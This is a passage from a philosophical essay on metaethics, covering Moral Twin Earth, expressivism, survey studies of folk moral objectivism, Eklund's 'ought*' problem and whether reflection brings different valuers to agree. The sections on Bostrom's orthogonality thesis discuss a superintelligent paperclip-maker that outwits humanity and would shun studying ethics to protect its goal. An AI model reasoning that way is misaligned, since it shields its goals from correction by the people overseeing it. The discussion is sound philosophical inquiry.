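Sean Holland extended the argument to theories that, like Lewis's, tie value to people's responses. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* objects that the extension depends on Holland's choice of target, a "direct" response-dependent account of moral value. But the argument applies easily to the fixed reading. If we treat the contented world as a Moral Twin Earth where responses to paperclips govern the word "good", the fixed reading implies that we and its inhabitants don't really disagree. Expressivists can explain the disagreement more easily, because on their view one side expresses approval of the paperclips and the other disapproval.

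### Denying that the case is clear

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, naturalists usually reply either by trying to weaken the intuition that the Earthling and the Twin disagree or by looking for an account of moral language that avoids the problem.

People who want to weaken the intuition often complain that the story leaves too much out. It describes what regulates the Twins' use of "right" now, but not what would happen if they spent a century thinking about the misery that keeping promises sometimes causes. Perhaps they would come to use the word as we do. The same property might then regulate both words in the long run, and the naturalist could accept that people on the two planets disagree. Or perhaps nothing would ever change how the Twins use it, and someone who takes that possibility seriously may start to doubt that they were discussing rightness in the first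 place.

Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defended their argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. They had earlier defended it against David Copp in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000), where they say that Copp's attempts to escape the argument only help to show how deep the difficulties are.

In the paperclip case, the intuition that we disagree with the other side seems to depend on how closely their use of words resembles ours. If the people of the contented world feel guilty when they waste wire, tell their children off for it and lie awake wondering whether they have done enough, it is natural to translate their word as "good". If they use the word only to sort finished paperclips from faulty ones, "up to standard" is a better translation, and we have no reason to dispute their sorting.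 Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters, who fight wars over heaps, are somewhere in between, yet he holds that they and we are talking about different things. He accepts a conclusion that Horgan and Timmons treat as a reason to reject a theory that implies it.

### Conflict without contradiction

The other kind of reply is that the Earthling and the Twin can disagree without contradicting each other. C. L. Stevenson, an early expressivist, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Suppose that two sisters inherit a house. They agree about its price, the state of the roof and how much they loved their grandmother, but one wants to sell and the other wants to keep it. Neither believes anything that the other denies. Still, they can't both have what they want, and we would ordinarily say that they disagree.

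Marques (2019), in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, uses this idea to defend a theory like Lewis's. She takes an example from Ronald Dworkin's work on the nature of law. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit under the will of the grandfather he had murdered. The statute on wills had no explicit provision about murderers. Judge Gray read it literally and thought Palmer should inherit, but Judge Earl thought the legislators could not have meant murderers to profit from their crimes. Dworkin pointed out that if each judge used "law" for whatever met his own criteria, they were not disagreeing about anything. They would be like two people arguing about banks when one means savings banks and the other means riverbanks.

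That explanation must be incomplete, because the judges had to make a single decision about the money. Even if they meant different things by "law", one was for letting Palmer have it and the other was against. Marques says that talk about values states beliefs, expresses attitudes that guide action, and helps people build relationships by finding out what they have in common. On her view, when one person calls a thing good and another says it isn't, they may be ascribing different properties to it, each connected with what people like the speaker are disposed to value. But each also conveys an attitude, without strictly stating it, and the attitudes can conflict even when both statements are true. This is her answer to Egan's worry that people with different dispositions would have no common subject.

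A naturalist can borrow the idea and keep the rest of her theory. She can say that "morally right" refers to different properties on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth, but that a person who finishes deliberating and concludes "So this is what I ought to do" expresses a decision. The Earthling decides to break the promise, and the Twin would decide to keep it.

How well this works for the contented world depends on what people's attitudes are about. If we want music in our own lives and its inhabitants want paperclips in theirs, our wishes don't conflict, just as two diners can order different soups without conflict. But if we want *the universe* to contain music and they want it to contain as little as possible besides paperclips, the wishes can't both be satisfied. Our complaint is about what the universe contains, so it puts us at odds with them even if we never meet.

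But the example of the two sisters also shows the limits of the reply. When we learn that they want different things, we don't conclude that one of them is mistaken about the house. Similarly, the reply explains how we can quarrel with the admirers of paperclips, but it doesn't imply that they have *got something wrong*, as some people feel they have. Whether an adequate theory has to imply this depends partly on how common the feeling is, which psychologists have tried to find out.

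### What people say when psychologists ask

Philosophers with very different theories have assumed that ordinary people believe in objective moral truths. In a review of the research, Pölzler and Wright call the philosophers' evidence surprisingly weak, since much of it came from introspection or unsystematic observation of their students.

Early experiments seemed to support the assumption. Shaun Nichols (2004) told participants that John thinks it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it and that Fred thinks it isn't. About 78% said that one of the two was right and the other wrong, rather than that there is no fact of the matter. Goodwin and Darley (2008) asked people whether they agreed with many statements about facts, morals, conventions and taste, then told each participant that somebody else had given the opposite answer. Participants could say that the other person was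 surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was, that they themselves might be mistaken, or "other". For moral statements, 70% said that the other person was mistaken, only somewhat fewer than for factual statements, such as that the earth is not at the centre of the known universe.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suggested that people in these studies may have sounded like believers in objective moral truth only because they were thinking about people like themselves. Similarly, people in a northern country will say that anyone who denies January is a winter month is wrong, but they would answer differently if the question reminded them of Australia, where January is a summer month.

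In their first study, 223 philosophy students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. The students were told that a classmate thought the act wrong and that someone else thought it permissible. In a third of the conditions, the person who thought it permissible was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. In another third, he was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. In the rest, he was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose people have no interest in friendship or love and mainly want to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

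Each student saw one kind of judge and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two people must be wrong. The mean rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The less familiar the judge, the more willing students were to say that both could be right, even about killing a child.

The remaining five studies tested other explanations of this result. The table gives the means that Sarkissian and colleagues report for four of the six studies. All the participants were students.

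| Study | Participants | Cases compared | Mean agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one kind of judge each | 223, New York | Sam / Mamilon / Pentar | 5.4 / 4.4 / 3.2 |
| 3: all three judges side by side | 61, Charleston | Sam / Mamilon / Pentar | 5.2 / 4.3 / 3.7 |
| 5: a Mamilon on morals and on facts | 88, Duke | Moral / factual | 3.3 / 5.5 |
| 6: "one belief must be incorrect" | Part of 90, Duke | Moral / factual | 2.9 / 4.7 |
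| 6: "one must lack good reason" | Part of 90, Duke | Moral / factual | 4.4 / 3.0 |

Americans might simply think it rude to correct foreigners, so the second study repeated the first with 151 students in Singapore. The pattern was similar but weaker. The judge's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers there, compared with 16% in New York. In the third study, the students saw all three judges together. When people see cases side by side, they often correct differences in their answers that they regard as a bias, but these students did not.

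The fourth study, with 118 students, varied the killer as well as the judge, making Horace either American or Algerian. Horace's nationality made no significant difference overall, but the judge's identity still did. So the students were allowing that different judges could correctly give different verdicts on the same killing, which is closer to the fixed reading, with each judge using the words by his own standards. They weren't holding that killing a child is acceptable in places where people accept it, as the flexible reading might suggest.

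The students judged factual disagreements differently. When a classmate believed that cooks make pasta from flour, water and eggs, and a Mamilon believed that it grows on trees, most students thought one of them had to be wrong. The last study distinguished being incorrect from lacking good reasons. Its moral cases were robbing the Red Cross and breaking a promise to take a sick child to hospital. In these cases, students tended to deny that either belief had to be incorrect, but they were more inclined than in the factual cases to say that somebody lacked a good reason for his belief.

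In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), Joshua Knobe explained his and his fellow researchers' hypothesis that people move towards relativism the more they open their minds to other perspectives. Studies of children fit this fairly well. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues (2004) found that all the five- and seven-year-olds they asked, and 94% of the nine-year-olds, thought that only one of two children who disagreed about hitting could be right. In *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, 136 children aged four, six and nine heard two judges disagree about moral matters. Only the nine-year-olds were more likely to say that both could be right when the judge who approved was an extraterrestrial than when that judge belonged to their own group.

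### Doubts about the answers

Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, defend the older picture for harmful acts that people see as unjust. In these cases, they think, people believe that only the party who condemns the act is correct. If they are right, students' answers about the Pentars need another explanation. A student who pictures a creature without love or friendship may doubt that it understands what killing a child involves, and so excuse its opinion without thinking it true.

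How participants understand the questions is also unclear. Pölzler and the philosopher James Beebe have argued that many of the standard questions do not measure belief in objective truth well. A participant who says that two people can disagree about lying without either being mistaken may be assuming that they have different lies in mind, perhaps one that saved a life. The participant would then be saying that circumstances matter, which every realist accepts. Sarkissian and colleagues gave both judges the same act to consider, which reduces this problem. Pölzler and Wright later designed studies to avoid such misunderstandings, and in 2020 they reported that most people leaned towards some form of anti-realism, though not the same form on every issue.

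Researchers now commonly report a mixed picture. Moss and colleagues (2025), summarising earlier findings in the journal *Cognition*, write that people seem to treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that they differ over which are which. Their answers also shift with how distant the other party is and whether they think most people agree about the issue. The spread of scores in the 2011 studies also suggests a mixed picture. In the first study, the standard deviations were all above 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a mean near the middle doesn't imply that the typical student was undecided. Many students probably held firm views in opposite directions.

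A reader who commented on Knobe's essay at the National Humanities Center (2010) gave a good reason to take such results seriously. If ordinary people grasp what their words mean, their judgements are evidence about that meaning. The fifth step of the Moral Twin Earth argument is a claim about how things seem, and a philosopher can be wrong that they seem that way to everybody. The Pentars are very close to the people of the contented world, and most of the students did not insist that one party had to be mistaken in their case. This counts in favour of theories on which both sides can speak truly.

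This point is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the people of Moral Twin Earth have families, consciences and promises, so they resemble the Mamilons more than the Pentars, and opinion about the Mamilons was divided. Second, the students judged whether one party had to be wrong, not whether the two disagreed. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe later described moral conflicts in which people tend to say both that the speakers disagree and that neither has to be wrong. If people generally talk about disagreement this way, Horgan and Timmons can't infer from an apparent disagreement that the two sides' claims are incompatible, and Marques's explanation of the conflict becomes more attractive.

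None of these results could show whether the contented world is bad. A survey might establish that by "witch" people mean a woman with magical powers, but it would leave open whether there are any witches. Error theorists like Mackie think that moral claims presuppose objective values, which, like witches, don't exist. If the students are relativists about Pentars, a realist can say that they are mistaken about morality, just as they might be about gravity. And a majority for one answer would only be a majority among us, since the Pentars could run the same survey and might get a different result.

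### Two vocabularies, both accurate

Suppose we and the people of the contented world do mean different things, and everything each side says is true. We would still need to decide what to do with the iron. Matti Eklund thinks philosophers have overlooked how serious this problem is. He set it out in his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) and returned to it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026).

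Eklund uses *normative role* for whatever distinguishes our use of words like "ought" from our use of other words. The details are open, but the role plausibly includes settling what to do and criticising people who don't do it. He then imagines a community whose word "ought*" has the same normative role as our "ought" but applies to different actions. For example, it might be true that we ought to turn the last of the iron into piano wire and also true that we ought* to turn it into paperclips, even though we can't do both.

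It doesn't help to say that we ought to do what we ought to do, because it is equally true that we ought* to do what we ought* to do. If we say that we have reasons to follow "ought", the other community can say that they have reasons* to follow "ought*". Tristram McPherson, reviewing *Choosing Normative Concepts*, describes one of Eklund's characters, Bad Guy, whose motives and actions perfectly fit the concepts of his own community. When we tell him that he ought not to have done something, he correctly answers that he did what he ought* to have done, and he can answer every further criticism with a matching criticism of us. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he borrows from McPherson.

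Realists have often supposed that they were safe from such worries, since they hold that the facts don't depend on what anybody thinks. Eklund argues that this independence is not enough. *Mere realism*, in his terms, is the view that some claims about what we ought to do are true independently of our minds. But claims about what we ought* to do could be true in the same way. The contented world could then be objectively bad and objectively good*, and both sides could live by facts they had discovered. An *ardent realist* also thinks that reality itself favours some ways of acting and valuing over others, so that someone guided by "ought*" is missing something, however accurate his beliefs.

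To say this, the ardent realist needs a sense in which "ought" is *privileged* over "ought*". Eklund thinks any attempt to supply one faces a dilemma. She might explain privilege normatively, for instance by saying that the privileged concepts are the ones we ought to use. But the other community's concepts are the ones we ought* to use, so they are privileged*. Or she might explain privilege descriptively, for instance by saying that our concepts pick out more fundamental features of the world. Then the other community can ask why that should settle how to live. Physics may describe the world's fundamental features better than any morality does, but nobody thinks this makes physics a guide to what to do.

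Eklund is more sympathetic to another strategy, denying that "ought*" is possible. If a word's normative role alone fixes what it refers to, then any word that settles deliberation as our "ought" does must refer to the same thing. The people of the contented world would then be talking about the same thing as we are, and one side would be wrong. This would vindicate the intuition about Moral Twin Earth. But leading theories of reference include other factors, such as causes or shared opinions, and it is mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could determine which actions it is true of. Even if this could be explained, another community might guide its life by a system of concepts, none of which matched any of ours. Its members would have no word with the role of "ought", and we could still wonder whether to live by their system or our own.

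Some philosophers have hoped that expressivism would help. Eklund disagrees, using R. M. Hare's view as an example. Hare held that moral judgements are prescriptions that apply to everyone in the same position and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features alone. If he succeeded, anyone who makes moral judgements would be committed to consequentialism. But a paperclip-maker could instead make "moral*" judgements, which lack one of these features, so Hare's derivation would not commit the paperclip-maker to stopping.

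### Parochial and cosmopolitan ethics

Shamik Dasgupta draws a similar contrast between *parochial* and *cosmopolitan* ethics, using the notion of moral status and an invented rival, "shmoral status". A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Suppose we count every being that can suffer as having moral status, while the people of the contented world organise their lives around shmoral status, which belongs to whatever can make a paperclip. A dog then has only moral status, and an unfeeling wire-bending machine has only shmoral status. If only one of the two can be saved from a fire, our rules favour the dog and theirs favour the machine.

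In parochial ethics, we take one of these concepts for granted and work out its consequences. We might ask whether fish have moral status, and somebody in the contented world might ask whether a pair of pliers has shmoral status. These questions can be hard, and people can get them wrong. Cosmopolitan ethics is about which of the two concepts to live by. Answering every parochial question correctly would not settle that, because both sides could know exactly what has moral status and what has shmoral status and still save different things from the fire.

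Dasgupta concludes that no standard is privileged and that we have to choose. The argument for this is much like Eklund's. If we say that moral status is more important, the other side will say that shmoral status is more important*. Any fact we mention will either belong to one side's vocabulary or leave open what to do, so we can't settle the question by appealing to facts.

A realist's best reply is that this argument moves too quickly from what each side can say to what is the case. Suppose a man calls a belief "true*" if it is either true or printed in his favourite newspaper. He can match every remark we make about truth. If we tell him that his belief about the election is false, he will answer that it is true*, and that he aims at truth* as we aim at truth. His answers are correct, but hardly anyone would conclude that truth and truth* are equally good aims for belief. A supporter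 of the symmetry argument could accept that they are equally good. But he wants us to believe his conclusion because his argument supports it, and someone with a rival notion of support* could reject that conclusion without making any mistake by their own standard.

A realist can say something similar about value. On her view, moral status has authority over what people do, while shmoral status merely guides those who happen to care about it. The other side can invent "authority*" and claim it for shmoral status, but inventing the word doesn't make authority* a rival to authority. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that Eklund's strategy about reference would do nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer his leading challenge without it. In an earlier review of Eklund, McPherson complained that he rejects the appeal to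 genuinely normative properties in a single paragraph. Another review, *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), suggests that ardent realists should start from how normativity appears to us, as something with inherent authority to guide us.

This reply shows that a symmetry between two sets of speeches doesn't refute ardent realism, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the paperclip world is bad. If exactly one of the two standards has authority, the people of the contented world can think it is theirs, and paperclips may seem to them just as authoritative as kindness seems to us. McPherson notes that Eklund's problem brings a new kind of scepticism. All our beliefs about what we ought to do could be true, and we could act on every one of them, yet still be getting something important wrong.

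Someone who doubts that there is any such authority can resist Dasgupta in another way, by asking what "we have to choose" means. People normally choose for reasons. If we choose between moral and shmoral status by asking which would lead to less suffering, we will choose moral status, but we will have relied on our own values, which is parochial ethics again. If we set all our values aside, we have nothing to choose by, and it is unclear why we should choose at all. Eklund is inclined to think that the further question is illusory, and that there are only facts about what we ought to do and facts about what we ought* to do.

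People sometimes change the concepts they live by, and for good reasons. European gentlemen were once willing to kill or die for honour, and each could have said accurately what it required after an insult. Their descendants gave up duelling partly because it left widows and orphans. They could judge honour this way because they didn't question all their values at once, and still cared about their families and disliked pointless death. A person who had to choose between all of our values and all of those of the contented world would have no other values to judge by.

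## Whether careful thought would bring different valuers to agree

People with different values might come to agree if they knew all the facts and thought for long enough, which philosophers call *convergence*. If so, we might never have to choose between our values and those of the contented world. Beginners at chess argue about whether to bring the queen out early, and after a few years of study nearly all of them decide against it. If reflection on values works like this, more thought might change what the lovers of paperclips value, or what we value.

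### Who would have to agree

The strongest claim is that careful thought would lead *all reasoners* to the same values, including machines and the people of the contented world. It is easier to believe that *all human beings* would agree, since we have similar brains and childhoods. But even *one person* might not settle on a single set of values. Suppose a woman would become a hedonist if she read Bentham first, and a devout Catholic if she read Augustine first. Then there is no single set of values that she would reach by reflection, because the result depends on which book she started with.

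The table shows what would follow for each metaethical position.

| Position | If all reasoners would agree | If only human beings would agree | If one person's conclusions depend on where she starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Some evidence that reflection leads to the truth | Weaker evidence, because humans share a history | Reflection looks unreliable, but the truths stay as they were |
| Subjectivism | The fixed and flexible readings agree about any world with people in it | "We" can mean the whole human race, but aliens may still judge differently | There may be no single answer to what she would value under ideal conditions |
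| Constructivism | Every standpoint supports the same conclusions, as Korsgaard hoped | Human eccentrics are wrong by their own lights, but alien ones may not be | Her standpoint settles less than she thinks |
| Expressivism | Nobody holds a stable view that the rest of us reject | No human being does | A judgement may survive one series of improvements and not another |
| Error theory | Mackie loses his argument from disagreement and keeps the one from queerness | His argument from disagreement is weaker | Nothing much changes |

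Subjectivists would gain the most if careful thought led all reasoners to agree. It would then not matter whether we judged the contented world by the values we would hold after reflection or by those its inhabitants would. But agreement doesn't imply a verdict against paperclips, since everyone might become a hedonist and think the contented world very good.

### Smith's condition

Michael Smith's account of right action requires convergence, unlike realism, which doesn't define the truth by what anyone would come to want. On his view, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to certain principles of reason, and any rational creature that deliberated this way would have the same desire. His example is a principle of limited altruism, on which relieving someone's pain is desirable if you can do it, at least when nothing counts against it. Smith compares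 this to the principle that we should want the means to our ends. A man who thinks it desirable to cure his headache, and knows that an aspirin would cure it, is irrational if he has no desire at all to take one. If limited altruism is also a principle of reason, a man who knows he can relieve someone's pain and has no desire to do so is irrational in the same way.

If there are no such principles, Smith says, every judgement that an act is right is strictly speaking false. That would include the judgement that it is right to help an injured child. We could then accept an error theory like Mackie's, or decide that rightness is less than we thought and tie it to the desires of people like ourselves.

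Philippa Foot suggested an account of morality that doesn't depend on what every rational creature would want. On her account, a moral person simply loves things like justice and truth, as the people of Leningrad loved their city during the siege. They defended it without being troubled that they might not have loved it. Smith replies that a man from Leningrad knows he would have loved Berlin if he had grown up there, so it would be absurd for him to disapprove of Berliners for loving Berlin. But people who care about justice do disapprove of those who don't, and think they are making some kind of mistake. If caring about justice were like loving one's home town, we would have no more reason to disapprove of the unjust than of people who grin all the time, which Smith finds annoying but doesn't regard as a mistake.

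Smith's argument bears less directly on the contented world than one might expect, because all rational creatures might agree about how to treat one another and still disagree about what to fill the universe with. He allows that we are happy to leave some differences unresolved, such as whether Turner was a better painter than Pollock. If we object to a universe of paperclips because it is dull, our disagreement with those who value it may be of this kind. The people of the contented world could also accept limited altruism and rush to help anyone who caught a finger in the wire-cutter.

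The condition may also be empty. Suppose a paperclip-maker is coherent and well informed but indifferent to other people's pain. Smith can call her irrational, but if her indifference is the only evidence of this, then "all rational creatures would agree" just means that everyone who agrees with us would agree. In the same symposium, Lewis similarly objected that it wouldn't help to "juggle terms" by counting a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality. Smith answers that justification has to stop somewhere. We are disposed to say that seven and five make twelve, and we ultimately have to take that disposition for granted, but this doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary. He is right about arithmetic, but the maker could say the same about a principle that bending loose wire is always desirable. She presumably agrees with us about seven and five, since she has to count her paperclips,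 but we have no comparable agreement about pain or wire to appeal to.

### Intelligence and the love of paperclips

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis seems to rule out all reasoners converging on the same values, at least if reasoning well requires only intelligence. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. He thinks human beings are a poor guide to what other minds might be like. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently thought the women were attractive in themselves, and didn't ask whether a giant insect would find them so. Anyone who assumes that any clever machine would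 find paperclips boring may be making the same mistake.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. If it is true, most intelligent beings could still agree about values, but their intelligence wouldn't guarantee it. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He also doesn't claim that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal we liked.

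Some moral realists think careful thought would lead different valuers to agree, or at least make agreement likely. They argue that to outwit humanity, a machine would have to master mathematics, psychology and much of moral philosophy. It would be strange if such a mind discovered everything else but never noticed that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Parfit's man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays seems to be missing something that a sufficiently intelligent being shouldn't miss. People have also reasoned their way out of some of the inclinations evolution gave them, so a machine might reason its way out of valuing paperclips.

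Suppose realism is true and paperclips really are not worth pursuing. The argument still needs two further premises:

- *Knowledge:* a sufficiently intelligent being would come to know the facts about value.
- *Motivation:* knowing them would move it strongly enough to overcome its love of paperclips.

The knowledge premise is doubtful because someone can be mistaken about value without failing at anything else. False beliefs about steel will make an engineer's bridges fall down, but false beliefs about the worth of paperclips won't stop a maker from producing them. The maker's values may contain no contradiction, and no experiment will go wrong because of them. A realist can reply that good reasoning does more than remove contradictions, and that it sometimes allows us to grasp a new truth. Perhaps it does, but then it involves more than skill at planning. Bostrom allows for a being that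 plans perfectly but lacks whatever other faculty is needed to grasp moral facts.

The motivation premise depends on what the being originally wanted. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in the far future will aim at what is good, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse distinguish wanting to do what is best, *whatever that turns out to be*, from wanting some particular thing that one happens to think best. A maker who produced paperclips because she wanted to do what was best would stop when she learned that they were worthless, but one who simply wanted paperclips would have no reason to stop. Bostrom points out that a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh whatever motivation the knowledge brought with it.

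Some philosophers, called internalists, think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat averse to doing it. This would support the motivation premise, but it makes the knowledge premise harder to defend. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if moral beliefs move people to act against their own interests, people may prefer not to acquire them. Many of us, for example, would rather not hear how much we ought to give to charity. Likewise, if a paperclip-maker foresaw that studying ethics would end its interest in paperclips, its present goal would give it a reason not to study ethics.

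The table shows what happens when one or both premises fail.

| Does it come to know the facts about value? | Would knowing them move it? | What it does | Could we argue it out of making paperclips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops making paperclips | We wouldn't need to |
| Yes | No | Goes on, knowing that they are worthless | No, because it already agrees with us |
| No | Yes | Goes on, perhaps believing that they are worthwhile | Yes, if we could get it to see the facts |
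| No | No | Goes on | No, though we might change its opinions |

There may be nothing incoherent about a being that knows paperclips are worthless and makes them anyway. Foot gives the example of a man who knows that etiquette requires him to answer a third-person letter in the third person, but doesn't care. She thought morality might be similar. If Smith is right that moral judgements are different, the being would be irrational, but it could still be very good at making paperclips.

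### Whether human beings are close enough

Humans start out much closer to one another than to a paperclip-maker. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether they are close enough to converge. He begins with Yudkowsky's view that value is *fragile*, so that a future shaped by almost all of our values could still be worthless to us. For example, if our successors lost only the capacity for boredom, they might replay one perfect experience forever.

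The reasoning behind this is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree on nearly every choice people ordinarily face. But a being powerful enough to rearrange the galaxies would choose from far more possibilities, and the best arrangement by one set of values might be no better than a random one by the other.

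An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Ben cares only about pleasure, and Ann cares about pleasure and variety. The last two columns show Ann's score for each future if she multiplies the two goods and if she adds them.

| Future | Pleasure | Variety | Ben's score | Ann's score, multiplying | Ann's score, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
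| Build a hospital | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 12 |
| Repeat one perfect moment forever | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Fill the galaxies with varied lives | 500 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 1,000 |

Ann and Ben agree as long as the only question is whether to build a hospital. Once they can do anything, Ben will choose to repeat the perfect moment. For Ann, this is the worst future on the list if she multiplies the goods together, but as good as the one full of varied lives if she adds them. So a small difference in values leads to disaster only if the goods depend on one another in a certain way, and we can't settle whether ours do by thinking about optimisation in general. Carlsmith likewise says that the argument isn't conclusive and that its supporters need to explain when and why the values diverge.

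If value *is* fragile, though, we may have reason to worry about people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition, or with a life of illusion in an experience machine. If they would still think so after reflection, Yudkowsky would in effect have to count them as paperclippers. People who seem to agree about almost everything may also want very different futures. Classical utilitarians aim for the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians aim only to reduce suffering. They often read the same blogs and think in the same style, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares this kind of divergence to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West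 Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but later one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

A defender of human convergence can say that reflection would bring these people back together, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Also, much of what people want is for themselves or their families. If Bob wants himself to flourish and Sally wants the same for herself, thinking harder may not give them a common goal.

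Carlsmith's title refers to how far such distrust could go. Someone who doesn't trust God or machines with the future may stop trusting other people with it, and then stop trusting his own future self, who might be changed by reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, and that we should be wary of judging one another by what each of us would do as dictator of the galaxies. People with different values have lived together so far partly because nobody has had that much power.

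### What sixty societies have in common

Anthropologists have looked for values that human beings share. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies around the world and found 962 observations of whether people thought one of these behaviours good or bad. All but one recorded approval. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. Seven other passages about the Chuuk, however,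 recorded approval of respecting property.

The accounts didn't mention every value in every society. Approval of respecting property appeared in 54 of the 60 societies, of helping relatives in 47, and of fair division in only nine. Curry and colleagues think that much of this variation reflects what the ethnographers happened to write down. Their method recorded only whether a value was present, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family before the group and others putting the group first.

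This is good evidence that people start with similar moral rules, but convergence concerns the views they would hold after careful thought. In a comment published with the Curry article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks whether the theory is undermined by utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has any special moral weight, or by communities of anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. These examples also suggest that people who start with the common rules can argue themselves out of some of them.

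The rules have little to do with paperclips. The people of the contented world have to share tools, guard their warehouses and trust one another to return what they borrow, so a visiting ethnographer might well record approval of all seven kinds of behaviour.

### What moral change can show

History seems to offer better evidence about reflection. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abandoned slavery and come to accept democracy and the equality of women. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the World Values Survey, which found that as societies industrialise they tend to move from traditional values towards secular ones and self-expression. If people made these changes because they were thinking better, we might expect more thinking to produce more agreement.

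But MacAskill and Moorhouse give several other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them won wars and industrialised first. Or the values may suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade when the economy changes. Trade and the fear of war also give people reasons to conform. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church regarded polygamy as a religious duty, and the American government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their change of mind may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that reflection leads people away from polygamy.

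Some of the changes also look more like regress. There was no factory farming in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much moral progress happened because people who suffered from an injustice campaigned against it. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude. The people of the reshaped world wouldn't either, since they have no complaint.

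People's agreement now is also weak evidence that they would agree after careful thought. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and people who have as much of them as they can use will have to decide what they want them for. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

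The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. Two people who walk downhill from opposite sides of a valley end up closer together, and a realist may think that the truth draws careful thinkers together in the same way. Better information does sometimes bring people closer to agreement. If they disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, finding out the consequences should end the dispute. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that too many questions will remain if there are no independent facts about value. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe, each utilitarian could lose most of what they hoped for by disagreeing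 about any of these questions.

They don't conclude that the future is hopeless. MacAskill once thought that its expected value, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The considerations in the essay led him to raise this to between 5% and 10%, partly because he hopes that people who disagree can still bargain.

### Agreement as evidence

When people agree about values, we have more reason to think they are right, unless their agreement has a common cause. In the same way, a story printed in two newspapers is more credible unless both copied it from the same agency. Human beings share an evolutionary history, and their societies have had to solve many of the same problems, so they could agree about a great deal whether or not it was true. A likely example is moral parochialism, the tendency to judge a wrong less severely when it happened far away or long ago, or when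 someone in authority approved of it. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found this tendency to roughly the same degree in Seoul and Los Angeles, and earlier research had found it in several Western societies and a number of small-scale ones. The pattern may reflect how moral reasoning evolved, and few of us would take it as evidence that a murder is less wrong if it happens on another continent.

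This is a version of the debunking problem, and it mainly concerns realists, who want to use agreement as evidence of something beyond the agreement itself. A subjectivist like Lewis doesn't need that evidence, because on his theory it doesn't matter how we got our dispositions.

Agreement with beings whose history was very different from ours would be better evidence. But Bostrom thinks that intelligent aliens who had evolved in groups might well share our loyalty to insiders and resentment of freeloaders, presumably for the same reasons we have them. The strongest evidence would come from a mind that had never needed to cooperate with anyone, had learned nothing about ethics from us, and still concluded that friendship was worth more than paperclips, but nobody has met such a mind.

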